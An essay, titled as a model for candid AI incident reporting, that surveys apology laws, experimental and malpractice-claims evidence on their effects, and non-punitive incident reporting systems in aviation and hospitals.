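# Apology laws as a model for candid AI incident reporting

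## What apology laws keep out of court

Apology laws prevent an expression of sympathy, and in some places an admission of fault, from being used to prove liability in a civil case. Most American states have one, and most of these laws deal with medical care. Legislators hoped that doctors would talk more openly to patients after something went wrong if their apologies couldn't be used against them, and that fewer patients would then sue. AI developers face a similar choice after an incident, because a candid account can warn others but can also become evidence against the company. Whether apology laws are a useful model for AI developers depends first on what the laws protect.

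The laws respond to a rule of evidence. Courts normally refuse hearsay (second-hand reports of what someone said outside court), but they make an exception for a party's own words. If a driver admits at the roadside that she caused a crash, the person she hit can repeat the admission to a jury. *Promoting and Protecting Apologetic Discourse through Law* (Kleefeld, 2017), a survey of apology legislation around the world, traces the fear of apologising to this rule. Lawyers and insurers therefore advised clients to avoid any kind of apology, as Insurance Journal (2000) reported when California passed its law.

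*The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* (Ross and Newman, 2021) cites a 2007 survey of 338 American physicians, of whom 95 per cent felt obliged to tell patients about harmful errors, but only 41 per cent had ever disclosed a minor error and 5 per cent a major one. These figures don't show how many of the physicians had a major error to disclose. Fear of a lawsuit was also only one of several reasons for silence, along with inexperience with such conversations and worry about reputation.

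The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, already contained some exceptions. Rule 407 bars using later repairs to prove negligence or a defect, and Rule 408 does the same for offers to settle a disputed claim and for what the parties say while negotiating. Rule 409 excludes an offer to pay an injured person's medical costs, but not an admission made with the offer. None of these rules covers a bedside apology made before anyone has made a claim.

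Massachusetts passed the first apology law in 1986. In the 1970s, a driver had hit and killed state senator William Saltonstall's daughter while she was riding her bicycle, and never apologised. In Kleefeld's retelling, Saltonstall later learned that the driver had wanted to apologise but feared the words could count as an admission in the lawsuit over her death. Saltonstall's successor, Robert Buell, introduced the bill at his request.

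Texas in 1999, California in 2000 and Florida in 2001 were the next states to follow Massachusetts, and their laws also covered accidents in general. Legislatures then turned to medicine, looking for ways to reduce malpractice suits. Kleefeld's table of statutes lists more than two dozen health care laws that took effect between 2003 and 2007. In 2005 Senators Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama proposed federal protection for medical apologies as part of a larger bill on error disclosure, but the bill never became law.

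### Sympathy and fault

The Massachusetts legislature's *Section 23D* covers statements, writings and gestures "expressing sympathy or a general sense of benevolence" about someone's pain, suffering or death, but does not mention fault. It applies only when the speaker addresses the injured person or their family and the event was an accident, not a wilful act.

California borrowed most of this wording and settled the point that Massachusetts had left open. *Evidence Code section 1160* (Public.Law) protects only "the portion" of a statement that expresses sympathy, and it adds that a statement of fault made along with it stays admissible. Maine's *Communications of sympathy or benevolence* (Maine Legislature, 2005) applies to medical care and lists "apology" among the protected expressions, but it does not shield a doctor's admission of fault. Its last sentence reads: "Nothing in this section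 prohibits the admissibility of a statement of fault."

All three are partial apology laws, which protect expressions of sympathy or regret but leave admissions of fault usable in court. Arizona has a full apology law, which protects both. The Arizona Legislature's *12-2605. Evidence of admissions; civil proceedings; unanticipated outcomes; medical care* includes "responsibility" and "liability" in the same protected list as "apology" and "sympathy".

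Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "I am sorry you are in pain. I gave you the wrong dose." Under a partial law, the patient's lawyer can offer only the second sentence as proof of liability. Under a full law, the lawyer can offer neither for that purpose. The partial law therefore protects an expression of sympathy that proves almost nothing about fault, but not the admission that a candid doctor has most reason to worry about.

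Section 23D does not mention fault, so its effect on a statement that mixes sympathy with an admission of fault was unsettled until the Massachusetts Appeals Court decided *John Nunes vs. Sarah Duffy & another* in 2022. In May 2014 Sarah Duffy, a high school student driving a Jeep, edged into a road in Duxbury past two parked work trucks that blocked her view. John Nunes, on a motorcycle, could not stop in time and hit the Jeep. Nunes testified before trial that Duffy told him three times, "I'm so sorry. It was all my fault." Duffy did not remember saying that the accident was her fault. The trial judge treated the whole statement as an expression of sympathy and excluded it. The jury found that neither Duffy nor the company that owned the trucks had been negligent.

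The Appeals Court held that "I'm so sorry" was inadmissible but that "It was all my fault" was an admission of liability that the jury should have heard. Since the trial had been almost entirely about who caused the crash, the court threw out the judgments and ordered a new trial. Massachusetts judges had made much the same distinction long before the statute. In 1950 the state's highest court upheld a verdict in a case where the jury had heard a driver's "It's all my fault" together with his apology, and in 1962 it excluded a bar manager's remark that he was sorry about a customer's fall. Read this way, the 1986 law changed little. The Appeals Court also remarked that once a jury is going to hear the admission, the defence will probably want it to hear the apology too.

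Even the trial judge, who read the statute broadly, was ready to let the jury hear Duffy's remark about not having seen the motorcycle. A factual remark like this expresses no sympathy, so a law that protects only expressions of sympathy does not keep it out of court.

A full apology law narrows this problem without removing it. In the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Coleman v. Amon* (2021), the parents of a baby who suffered brain damage during a vaginal delivery sued their obstetrician. The mother testified that he had told her he was very sorry and felt he had let the family down, which he denied saying. She also testified that when her husband asked whether the injury would have happened if they had stayed with the planned caesarean, the doctor put his head down and answered "No". The trial judge excluded the apology. The judge then asked why the answer about the caesarean would not be admitted,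 and the doctor's side replied that their request to exclude evidence did not cover it.

"I gave you the wrong dose" admits error more directly than that "No", so Arizona's reference to "responsibility" probably covers it. But the statute's list of protected expressions doesn't mention plain accounts of events. The appeals court upheld the statute against several constitutional challenges but held that it bars an apology only when offered as an admission. A lawyer may still use the apology for another purpose, such as attacking the credibility of a witness who tells a different story.

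### Counting the laws

Ross and Newman counted laws in 39 states and the District of Columbia as of October 2020, nine of them full and 31 partial. Of the partial laws, 22 expressly leave admissions of fault usable in court and nine do not address them. The total has barely changed since. Lesaca (2026), in *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits*, cites a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures of 39 states, the District and Guam. Dulski (2026), testifying to Rhode Island legislators for the hospital group Care New England, also gave the figure as 39.

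Rhode Island is the only New England state without an apology law. A House bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would have created another partial apology law, but LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists it as dead after a committee held it for further study. Legilist's *SB 2054* (2026) lists a proposed substitute text of 22 May as the latest action on the Senate version.

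Other published totals differ, partly because of their dates. *Apology Laws*, an article for clinicians, gives the National Conference's 2014 figure as 36 states, while AHRQ PSNet's *"Sorry" is never enough* (2019), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, gives 38. Sources also differ on whether to count Illinois. According to Kleefeld, the state began in 2005 to protect medical apologies made within 72 hours, lost the provision in 2010 when its Supreme Court struck down the act that contained it, and left apologies out when it re-enacted the section in 2013. Ross and Newman still include Illinois. *"I'm Sorry" Laws by State*, in the emergency physicians' magazine ACEP Now, lists it among 12 states without a law, which leaves 38 with one.

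The number of laws in each category, full or partial, is less certain than the total. One court treated Ohio's law as partial, but an Ohio appeals court later decided that "apology" included an admission of error. Kleefeld finds broad protection in Oklahoma, Oregon, West Virginia and Wyoming, but Ross and Newman class all four states' laws as partial. Their entry for Massachusetts is based on the 1986 accident statute, although the state has a separate and much stronger law for medical care.

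### Laws that reach mistakes and facts

That stronger law is the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 79L*. It includes "mistake" and "error" among the protected expressions and keeps them out of any judicial or administrative proceeding in a patient's case. But if the person who made the statement, or an expert witness for the defence, later contradicts it under oath on a material point, the original statement about the mistake becomes admissible for all purposes.

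The doctor who told her patient about the wrong dose keeps the protection as long as she stands by that account. If she testifies that the dose was correct, the patient's lawyer can present her earlier words to the jury as proof. Under the clause about experts, she can also lose the protection through an expert's testimony, even if her own account never changes. A hospital that admits an error and then contests it at trial therefore risks having the admission used as evidence. Section 79L also requires a provider to fully inform the patient when the provider's mistake leads to a significant medical complication.

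Legislatures outside the United States have extended apology laws beyond medicine. British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006, which Kleefeld describes as the first comprehensive law of its kind in the common-law world, protects admissions of fault in civil disputes generally and overrides insurance terms that might discourage an apology. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Apology Ordinance* (2017) does both and also covers statements of fact. It defines an apology as an expression of regret, sympathy or benevolence, including any part of that expression that admits fault or states a fact connected with the matter.

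In Hong Kong, both sentences of the wrong-dose example would therefore normally stay out of court. Before the law passed, a government paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2017) compared absolute protection for statements of fact with protection that could be lifted in exceptional circumstances, and the legislature adopted the second. A judge or other decision-maker may admit a factual statement in an exceptional case, such as when no other evidence exists on the issue, if doing so is just and equitable. They have no such discretion over admissions of fault.

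The ordinance applies in disciplinary and regulatory proceedings as well as civil courts, so it reaches further than Arizona's law, but it excludes criminal trials and coroners' inquests. It protects statements of fact only as part of an apology, and a chronology of an accident that expresses no regret, sympathy or sorrow does not meet the definition of one.

### Four kinds of protection

Apology laws make statements inadmissible, which people often confuse with three other forms of legal protection. A statement is inadmissible when the court will not allow it as evidence at trial. The patient in the example has still heard it, and her lawyer can look for other proof in the medical chart, the pharmacy's records or a nurse's testimony. Smoot (2017) points out in *Defense apologies at trial*, a guide for Californian lawyers who represent injured people, that an apology may contain factual admissions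 "useful to guide your discovery". Discovery is the stage before trial when each side must hand over documents and answer questions, and the Hong Kong ordinance expressly leaves it unchanged.

Privilege lets someone withhold a document or communication from the other side, as a client can with a lawyer's advice. The Arizona Court of Appeals compared the state's apology law to a privilege statute because both exclude relevant evidence to serve a public policy. But an apology law does not let anyone withhold documents from the other side, so a hospital with no other protection must still produce an internal email recording the wrong dose.

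Under a regulatory safe harbour, a regulator promises to waive or reduce penalties for someone who meets stated conditions, such as prompt reporting. That promise does not affect the patient's lawsuit. An apology law does not limit penalties in this way. Even where it keeps the apology out of a disciplinary hearing, the regulator can still act on other evidence.

Immunity from suit is the strongest protection because it bars injured people from recovering damages, whatever they can prove. Under an apology law, a patient can still sue but loses one piece of evidence.

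An admission's value as evidence varies. Malpractice cases usually require an expert to explain what competent care would have been, and several American courts have found a doctor's admission insufficient without that testimony. Kleefeld describes a 1994 Michigan case in which a needle broke off in a patient's arm and the surgeon allegedly said she had known it was too small. The majority of the state's Supreme Court held that the statement did not establish fault, because the expert evidence on the choice of needle was equivocal. An admission helps an injured person far more when the defendant kept few records and is the only one who knows what happened.

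## What experiments and malpractice claims show about apology laws

An apology after a medical injury can make a patient less likely to sue by reducing her anger, but it can also make her more likely to sue by revealing a mistake she had not suspected. Both effects remain under an apology law, because the patient still hears the apology.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that suing would cost a patient the equivalent of 40,000 dollars in money, time and stress, that winning would bring her 100,000, and that her anger adds 20,000 to the value she places on suing. She already suspects an error and puts her chance of winning at 30 per cent. Without an apology, suing is worth 50,000 dollars to her (30,000 from the expected award and 20,000 from anger), which is more than it costs, so she sues. If an apology removes her anger, suing is worth only 30,000 and she does not sue.

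Suppose a patient thinks she was unlucky and puts her chance of winning at 5 per cent. Suing is worth 25,000 dollars to her, so she doesn't sue. Then her doctor apologises and admits giving her the wrong dose. She is no longer angry, but she now puts her chance of winning at 50 per cent, because her lawyer can look for the dose in the pharmacy's records. Suing is now worth 50,000 dollars to her, so she sues.

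Surveys of people who sued mostly capture the anger effect. *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (Robbennolt, 2003) cites a 1994 survey of patients and relatives taking legal action, in which 37 per cent said they would not have sued if they had received a full explanation and an apology. A survey like this excludes patients who never sued because nobody told them about the error.

*Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) presents a formal model of how a doctor's apology affects the chance of a lawsuit. In its basic version, doctor and patient know equally well whether the doctor took proper care. An apology then makes a lawsuit more likely because it can be used as evidence and because it makes settlement easier, sparing the patient a costly trial. It also makes a lawsuit less likely because the patient is more reluctant to sue someone who has apologised. In the model, an apology law removes the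 apology's value as evidence, so doctors apologise more, fewer patients sue, and more of those who do sue settle. But if the doctor knows more than the patient about what went wrong, the model no longer gives a clear prediction.

### Robbennolt's settlement experiments

Robbennolt asked 145 university staff to imagine that a cyclist from their neighbourhood had hit them while they were walking, breaking their arm badly enough to need surgery. The cyclist had been riding fast and reaching for a water bottle, and then offered to cover their out-of-pocket costs. Some participants read that the cyclist had not apologised. Others read a partial apology, in which the cyclist said only that he or she was sorry they were hurt and hoped they would feel better, or a full apology, in which the cyclist added, "The accident was all my fault."

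| Apology | Would accept the offer | Unsure | Would reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 5% | 43% |
| Partial | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Full | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

The full apology also changed how people saw the cyclist and the offer. On a five-point scale, they rated the damage to the relationship at 2.00, compared with 3.29 without an apology, and they thought the same offer made up for more of their injury. The partial apology changed almost none of these ratings and mainly left people unsure what to do.

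These percentages come from groups of only about 20 people. The difference between the full-apology and no-apology groups in how many people accepted rather than rejected the offer narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Robbennolt then ran a larger experiment with 361 people that also varied how badly the pedestrian was hurt and how clearly the cyclist was at fault. In that experiment, apologies had no significant effect on whether people would settle. Full apologies again improved people's opinion of the cyclist. Partial apologies sometimes helped when the injury was minor or the fault unclear, but they could do harm when the injury was severe or the fault obvious.

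Both experiments also tested legal protection. In some versions, a neighbour who was a lawyer told participants whether a court could hear the apology, and said that the cyclist had known this before apologising. The information made no significant difference to how many people accepted the offer or what they thought of the cyclist, but so few people read each version that the experiments could have missed a moderate effect. Participants did notice the rule, since they were less likely to suspect that an unprotected apology was an attempt to avoid a lawsuit. Critics of apology laws, including Lee Taft, had argued that an apology without legal risk is morally empty. Taft acknowledged in *Apology Within a Moral Dialectic* (2005) that Robbennolt's findings would appeal to legislators.

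Robbennolt's later paper, *Apologies and Settlement Levers* (2006), found that apologies changed the values injured people bring to a negotiation in ways that should make settlement more likely. A University of Illinois account of her research describes a survey of more than 550 people about a hypothetical injury. Apologies reduced the amount of money respondents wanted, especially when the apology admitted fault.

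The cases were hypothetical, so the participants had no broken arm, medical bills or lawyer advising them. Robbennolt also asked them whether they would settle, not whether they would sue. They had read how the accident happened before they answered. In the first experiment, all the groups rated the cyclist's responsibility at about 4.5 out of 5, whether or not the cyclist had admitted fault, so they learned very little from the admission. The experiments could therefore measure how an apology affects anger, but not what happens when it reveals an error the patient didn't know about.

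### Evidence from malpractice claims

Data on real claims cover patients who knew nothing about an error, but malpractice claims rise and fall for many reasons besides apology laws. Because states passed their laws in different years, researchers can compare the change in claims in a state after its law took effect with the change over the same period in states without one. If claims fell by 10 per cent in states with a new law and by 4 per cent in states without one, researchers would attribute the 6-point difference to the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, is reliable only if claims in both groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

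Ho and Liu applied it to 225,319 payments in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments made on behalf of doctors and other health practitioners. The number of claims that ended in a payment rose by 14 to 15 per cent, and total payments rose by 20 to 27 per cent, so the laws at first appeared to have backfired.

Ho and Liu argue that the count of claims rose because cases were closing faster, not because more patients were suing. A claim enters the data bank only after someone pays, so faster settlement makes the count for recent years look higher. They checked this with the four states that had passed laws before 2002 and found that the increase came from recent incidents. For older incidents, where slow cases had time to close, the net effect was zero or possibly negative. Paid claims for insignificant injuries, which usually close quickly, fell by 16.7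 to 18.5 per cent. Closed cases involving the most severe injuries settled about 19 to 20 per cent faster, for 55,000 to 73,000 dollars less. Their companion paper, *What's an Apology Worth?*, estimated that the laws cut the average payment by 32,342 dollars, or 12.8 per cent.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the data bank leaves out every claim that ended without a payment. A fall in paid claims for small injuries could mean that fewer patients made claims, or that more claims went unpaid. The long-run conclusion also depends on only four states.

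McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, had more complete data. A national malpractice insurer gave them eight years of claims data covering 90 per cent of the country's physicians in one specialty, which they agreed not to name. The data included claims that ended without a payment, which made up more than half of the total. For physicians who regularly performed surgery, apology laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average payment. For those who did not, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment.

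A 2016 draft of the insurer study found that apology laws had only a small effect on a physician's chance of facing any claim in a given year, but made a lawsuit more likely. This suggests that patients who would once have settled or dropped a claim without going to court were suing instead.

McMichael also looked for effects on medical treatment. Doctors who fear lawsuits may order tests and procedures mainly to protect themselves, a habit known as defensive medicine. If apology laws reduced that fear, doctors should choose less intensive treatment. McMichael (2019), in *The Failure of "Sorry"*, examined more than 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks between 1999 and 2011, about a quarter of all heart attacks in the period. Doctors could treat these patients with drugs, a catheter to open the blocked artery, or bypass surgery.

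Apology laws did not change which treatment heart attack patients received, although earlier research on similar patients had found that caps on damages did. Patients stayed in hospital longer after a law passed, which McMichael reads as a sign of more defensive medicine. He also found some evidence of higher mortality. Length of stay is only indirect evidence about apologies, because many other things affect it.

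Insurance premiums are another measure, since insurers set them based on the claims they expect to pay. *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2021) used 19 years of premiums in general surgery, internal medicine and obstetrics, and found that apology laws raised them by 10 to 16 per cent. Ho and Liu found almost no effect on premiums in the same three fields, but their premium data ended in 2005, when many of the laws were new or had not yet passed, and they noted that premiums respond slowly.

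### Why the findings differ

Ho and Liu's data covered every kind of health practitioner but only claims that ended in a payment, while McMichael and his colleagues used an insurer's records of both paid and unpaid claims in a single specialty. Ho and Liu also combined full and partial laws, while the 2019 insurer study concentrated on partial ones. Both results could be correct if the laws sped up settlement of severe cases in general and increased lawsuits against the non-surgeons in that one specialty. The insurer's data are better evidence on whether the laws reduce lawsuits, because they include the claims that patients dropped.

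McMichael and his colleagues explain the split between surgeons and non-surgeons by what patients know. A patient injured during an operation can usually guess where the harm came from, but one whose doctor has treated her for years may not realise that an error made her illness worse, so an apology tells her more.

This explanation fits the difference between the two groups of doctors better than it fits the claim counts. If apologies mainly alerted patients who had suspected nothing, the total number of claims should have gone up. The total could still have stayed level if apologies also calmed about as many patients who would otherwise have made a claim.

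None of the claims studies had data on actual apologies. Ho and Liu write that "we do not observe actual apologies" and assume that the laws made them more common. Vanderbilt University (2017), describing early results from the insurer's data, says researchers had no way of knowing how many doctors apologised. Ho and Liu cite a survey of hospital risk managers in which 68 per cent said they would apologise when responding to a mistake and 33 per cent said they would accept responsibility. The claims studies can't show whether either figure rose after a law passed. They measure the effect of passing a law, which might be small either because apologies don't work or because doctors stayed quiet.

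### When apologies become too cheap

Seidmann and Frones (2025) argue in *Why Have Apology Laws Failed?* that the laws increased litigation mainly because claimants stopped dropping their claims. This explanation does not require patients to learn about hidden errors. In the model, a claimant can give up at any stage, and defendants may care about their future relationship with her.

Without an apology law, apologising is risky, because a claimant who goes to trial can use the apology as evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this risk costs a doctor 20,000 dollars. A doctor who wants to keep the patient's trust expects to gain 30,000 from apologising, and a doctor who only wants the case to go away expects to gain 10,000. Only the first doctor apologises, so a patient who receives an apology can infer that her doctor values the relationship, which may persuade her to drop the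 claim.

An apology law removes the 20,000-dollar risk, so both doctors apologise and the patient can't tell which kind she is dealing with. The apology gives her no reason to drop her claim, so she continues. Seidmann and Frones conclude that the laws subsidise apologies too heavily, because no defendant can use one as a credible signal and so no claimant quits before trial.

*Why do apology laws fail* (Varela, 2021) describes a closely related model, in which the law's effect depends on how much both sides value their relationship. When they value it highly, sincere doctors would have risked apologising anyway, so the law only adds insincere apologies. When they value it less, the risk may have kept even sincere doctors silent, so removing it can help the two sides settle. Varela uses this to explain why the laws increased lawsuits against non-surgeons, who often treat the same patients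 for years, but not against surgeons. However, non-surgeons' errors are also harder for patients to see, so the comparison can't distinguish this explanation from the one about hidden errors.

The signalling theory fits the claim counts better because it predicts that existing claims will go further even if no more patients make one. But both models were developed after the insurer study to explain its results, so those results are not an independent test. The signalling theory also assumes that patients trust an apology less once it carries no legal risk. Robbennolt's participants knew when an apology was protected and were just as willing to settle. However, they were judging a single cyclist and had not spent years hearing routine apologies from doctors.

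### Partial laws and the value of candour

Supporters of apology laws can reply that researchers have mostly tested the weak version. Most of the laws are partial, meaning they protect a doctor's expression of sympathy, which did little or nothing in Robbennolt's experiments, but not an admission of fault. On this view, the disappointing results show that protecting sympathy is not enough, but provide little evidence about the effect of protecting admissions.

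The available comparisons are weak, but they don't support this reply. Ho and Liu found no significant difference between full and partial laws. The 2016 draft of the insurer study estimated that full laws increased a non-surgeon's chance of facing a lawsuit by 75 per cent of the national average, against 50 per cent for partial laws. It also found that full laws reduced the average payment by 65,000 dollars, mainly because more claims ended with no payment. Only five states in the draft had full laws, and other researchers had counted as many as eight, so the estimates depend on a few states whose laws experts classify differently. If Seidmann and Frones are right, stronger protection could make the problem worse by reducing the legal risk of admitting fault as well.

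Another reply is that apology laws don't train doctors to apologise, and McMichael himself advises doctors not to apologise without training. Hospitals that trained staff to disclose errors and offered compensation reported fewer claims, but they changed much more than a rule of evidence.

The most important reply is that lawsuits are the wrong way to judge apology laws. The unsuspecting patient in the opening example sues because she has learned the truth, and if her doctor was negligent, she may be owed the money. According to AHRQ PSNet, earlier research shows that patients prefer full disclosure of errors, and Robbennolt cites a survey in which 98 per cent of patients wanted or expected their doctor to acknowledge an error. Varela quotes a British Columbia government paper whose reasons for an apology law included open dialogue and taking responsibility, as well as avoiding litigation.

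By this standard, an increase in lawsuits could be a good or bad sign. Patients may be suing because the law has made doctors more candid about errors, or because apologies have become routine and no longer mean anything. In Varela's model, an apology law can even reduce communication if apologising takes a little effort and doctors expect patients to reject the apology. To find out which is happening, researchers would need to record what doctors told patients before and after a law took effect.

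## How aviation, hospitals and cybersecurity protect candid reports

Aviation regulators have counted error reports for decades, sometimes before and after a change in the law, so they have some of the evidence on candour that the malpractice studies lacked. Most of their reporting systems follow the principle of just culture, which means not punishing people for honest mistakes they report, but still punishing recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing.

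The psychologist James Reason, who helped develop the idea, contrasts it with the "no-blame" policies of the 1990s. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), he objects that those policies ignored people who wilfully took risks and gave managers no way to tell culpable acts from blameless ones. Aviation organisations that had tried to separate the two judged only about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. One test they use is whether an equally qualified and motivated colleague could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If a controller misreads a confusing display and her colleagues admit they might have done so too, blaming her achieves little.

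An apology law covers what a doctor tells an injured patient, and it applies in the patient's lawsuit. Just culture usually covers what the doctor tells a safety body, which can use the report to warn others, and it limits punishment by an employer or regulator. If a doctor gave the wrong dose because two labels looked alike, an apology law might protect what she told the patient. Just culture would protect her report to the staff who can change the labels, though the patient may never learn of that report.

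### NASA's reporting system

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

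The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also punish them. In April 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the reports and began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA funding.

A pilot who accidentally descends below her assigned altitude can report it to NASA on a form with her name and contact details on a detachable strip. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may phone her for more detail. NASA then removes anything that could identify her, returns the strip to her as proof that she filed, and destroys the original report. It sends warnings about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them, such as an airport or the FAA, and publishes selected reports in a searchable database.

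NASA does not protect every report in this way. If a report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the reporter's name attached. It also sends accident reports, with the reporter's name, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what the pilot gains. Outside those two exceptions, the FAA may not use her report, or anything derived from it, to take action against her. It can still investigate if it learns of the altitude error from another source, such as radar, and it can formally record a violation. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

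- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it.

NASA's protection is a regulatory safe harbour that mainly covers near misses and hazards, whereas an apology law protects apologies, which matter most after someone has been hurt.

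### What happened when the protection changed

*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA programme that collected reports of near misses between aircraft from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year, and so few reports came in afterwards that it abandoned the programme. When NASA took over the later system in 1976, the number of reports rose about tenfold. Both accounts come from congressional testimony by aviation groups that wanted to keep immunity.

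The FAA had already offered to waive penalties in 1975, so immunity alone probably does not explain the tenfold rise. The later programme also sent reports to an independent recipient and had the support of pilots' and controllers' organisations, which had refused to cooperate with the FAA's version.

Immunity also made the rules harder to enforce. The original waiver covered everyone involved in an incident as soon as anyone reported it. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the FAA completed 324. He added that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Congressman John Burton replied that in about 28 per cent of the blocked cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether a report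 existed.

Under the compromise that followed, only people who file their own report can escape a penalty, and a previous violation disqualifies them. The system survived these limits. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days, 8,841 a month in 2023, and now generally receives more than 10,000. Air traffic has also grown and filing online is easier, so the increase can't be attributed to candour alone.

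In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors.

In 2001 the Danish parliament made flight safety reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains how this works for air traffic controllers. A controller who reports an incident within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. A controller who fails to report can be fined, and breaching a reporter's confidentiality is an offence. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps her immunity only if she reports it as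 well. Her employer may still retrain her or remove her from duty if she is no longer competent.

Reports of problems in flight operations rose by more than 75 per cent after the law changed, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Part of this rise may have been a recovery from a fall between 1996 and 1998. If reports were still at their 1998 level when the law changed, a 75 per cent increase would have left them slightly below their 1996 level.

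Controllers' reports rose from 15 to 980 in a year, but most of the new reports covered types of event that the earlier total did not include. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. Danish aviation bodies had already warned that controllers were hiding such incidents for fear of sanctions, so greater candour is a more likely explanation than a tripling of the incidents themselves.

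The Danish figures cannot show how much of the increase came from immunity. Parliament introduced the duty to report at the same time, and the air traffic control company briefed its staff extensively, hired investigators and told the people who filed reports what it had found. The fall after 1997 is better evidence about confidentiality, because Christensen mentions no other rule change then.

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since late 2015, also combines a duty to report with protection. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation staff must report listed events within 72 hours. Member states may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn of only from a report, and employers may not penalise staff for them. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law takes precedence over them.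 *Protection of the source of information* (2008), part of an earlier EU regulation, similarly barred proceedings, except in cases of gross negligence.

In Belgium, controllers' reports rose by 62 per cent between 2015 and 2016. *Safety culture*, published by the country's air traffic control company, skeyes, attributes part of the rise to the regulation's longer list of events that staff must report, a change that can increase reports even if nobody becomes more candid.

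Aviation bodies do not interpret report counts consistently either. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* quotes NASA welcoming the high number of reports in 2023. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining* (2026) treats a projected fall in annual reports from US Air Force transport and refuelling crews, from 688 to 543, as a problem. *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from the charter aviation safety group ACSF, suggests that a fall in the group's reports could reflect safer flying or lower participation. NASA's total dropped by 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

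An independent estimate of how many incidents occurred would help to distinguish between these explanations. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Errors that leave no physical trace are much harder to count independently.

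### Accident reports in lawsuits

The U.S. Code also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a damages suit over that accident. eCFR's *Definitions* applies the ban to the report containing the Board's determinations, including the probable cause. The investigators' separate factual reports remain admissible. A passenger's family can therefore show a jury what investigators found in the wreckage, but not a Board conclusion that poor maintenance caused the crash.

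The line between facts and conclusions can still cause disputes. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It* describes a case in which one side argued that it was using only the Board's factual findings. The court excluded the report anyway, along with the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

Railways have a similar rule for reports that companies write themselves. The U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, which derives from a 1910 law, keeps the accident reports that railway companies must file with the government out of such lawsuits.

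### Hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives legal privilege to the error reports and analyses that American hospitals send to a patient safety organisation, a body that studies such reports from many providers. With limited exceptions, patients cannot obtain this material for a lawsuit, and courts and disciplinary bodies cannot admit it as evidence. The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing employees who report in good faith.

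The privilege does not cover medical records or other documents that a hospital keeps for separate purposes. The patient who received the wrong dose can obtain the chart that records it, but not the analysis of why the doctor confused the labels. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the privilege also did not cover incident reports that state law required.

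Some hospitals go further and tell patients what their investigations found. The University of Michigan Health System began a disclosure-and-compensation programme in 2001. It investigates injuries and complaints and explains the findings to the patient. If its care was at fault, it apologises and offers payment. If it believes the care was reasonable, it says so and defends itself against any claim.

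*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared Michigan's claims before and after the disclosure program began. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Total liability costs fell by about 59 per cent. However, the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across the state in the later years.

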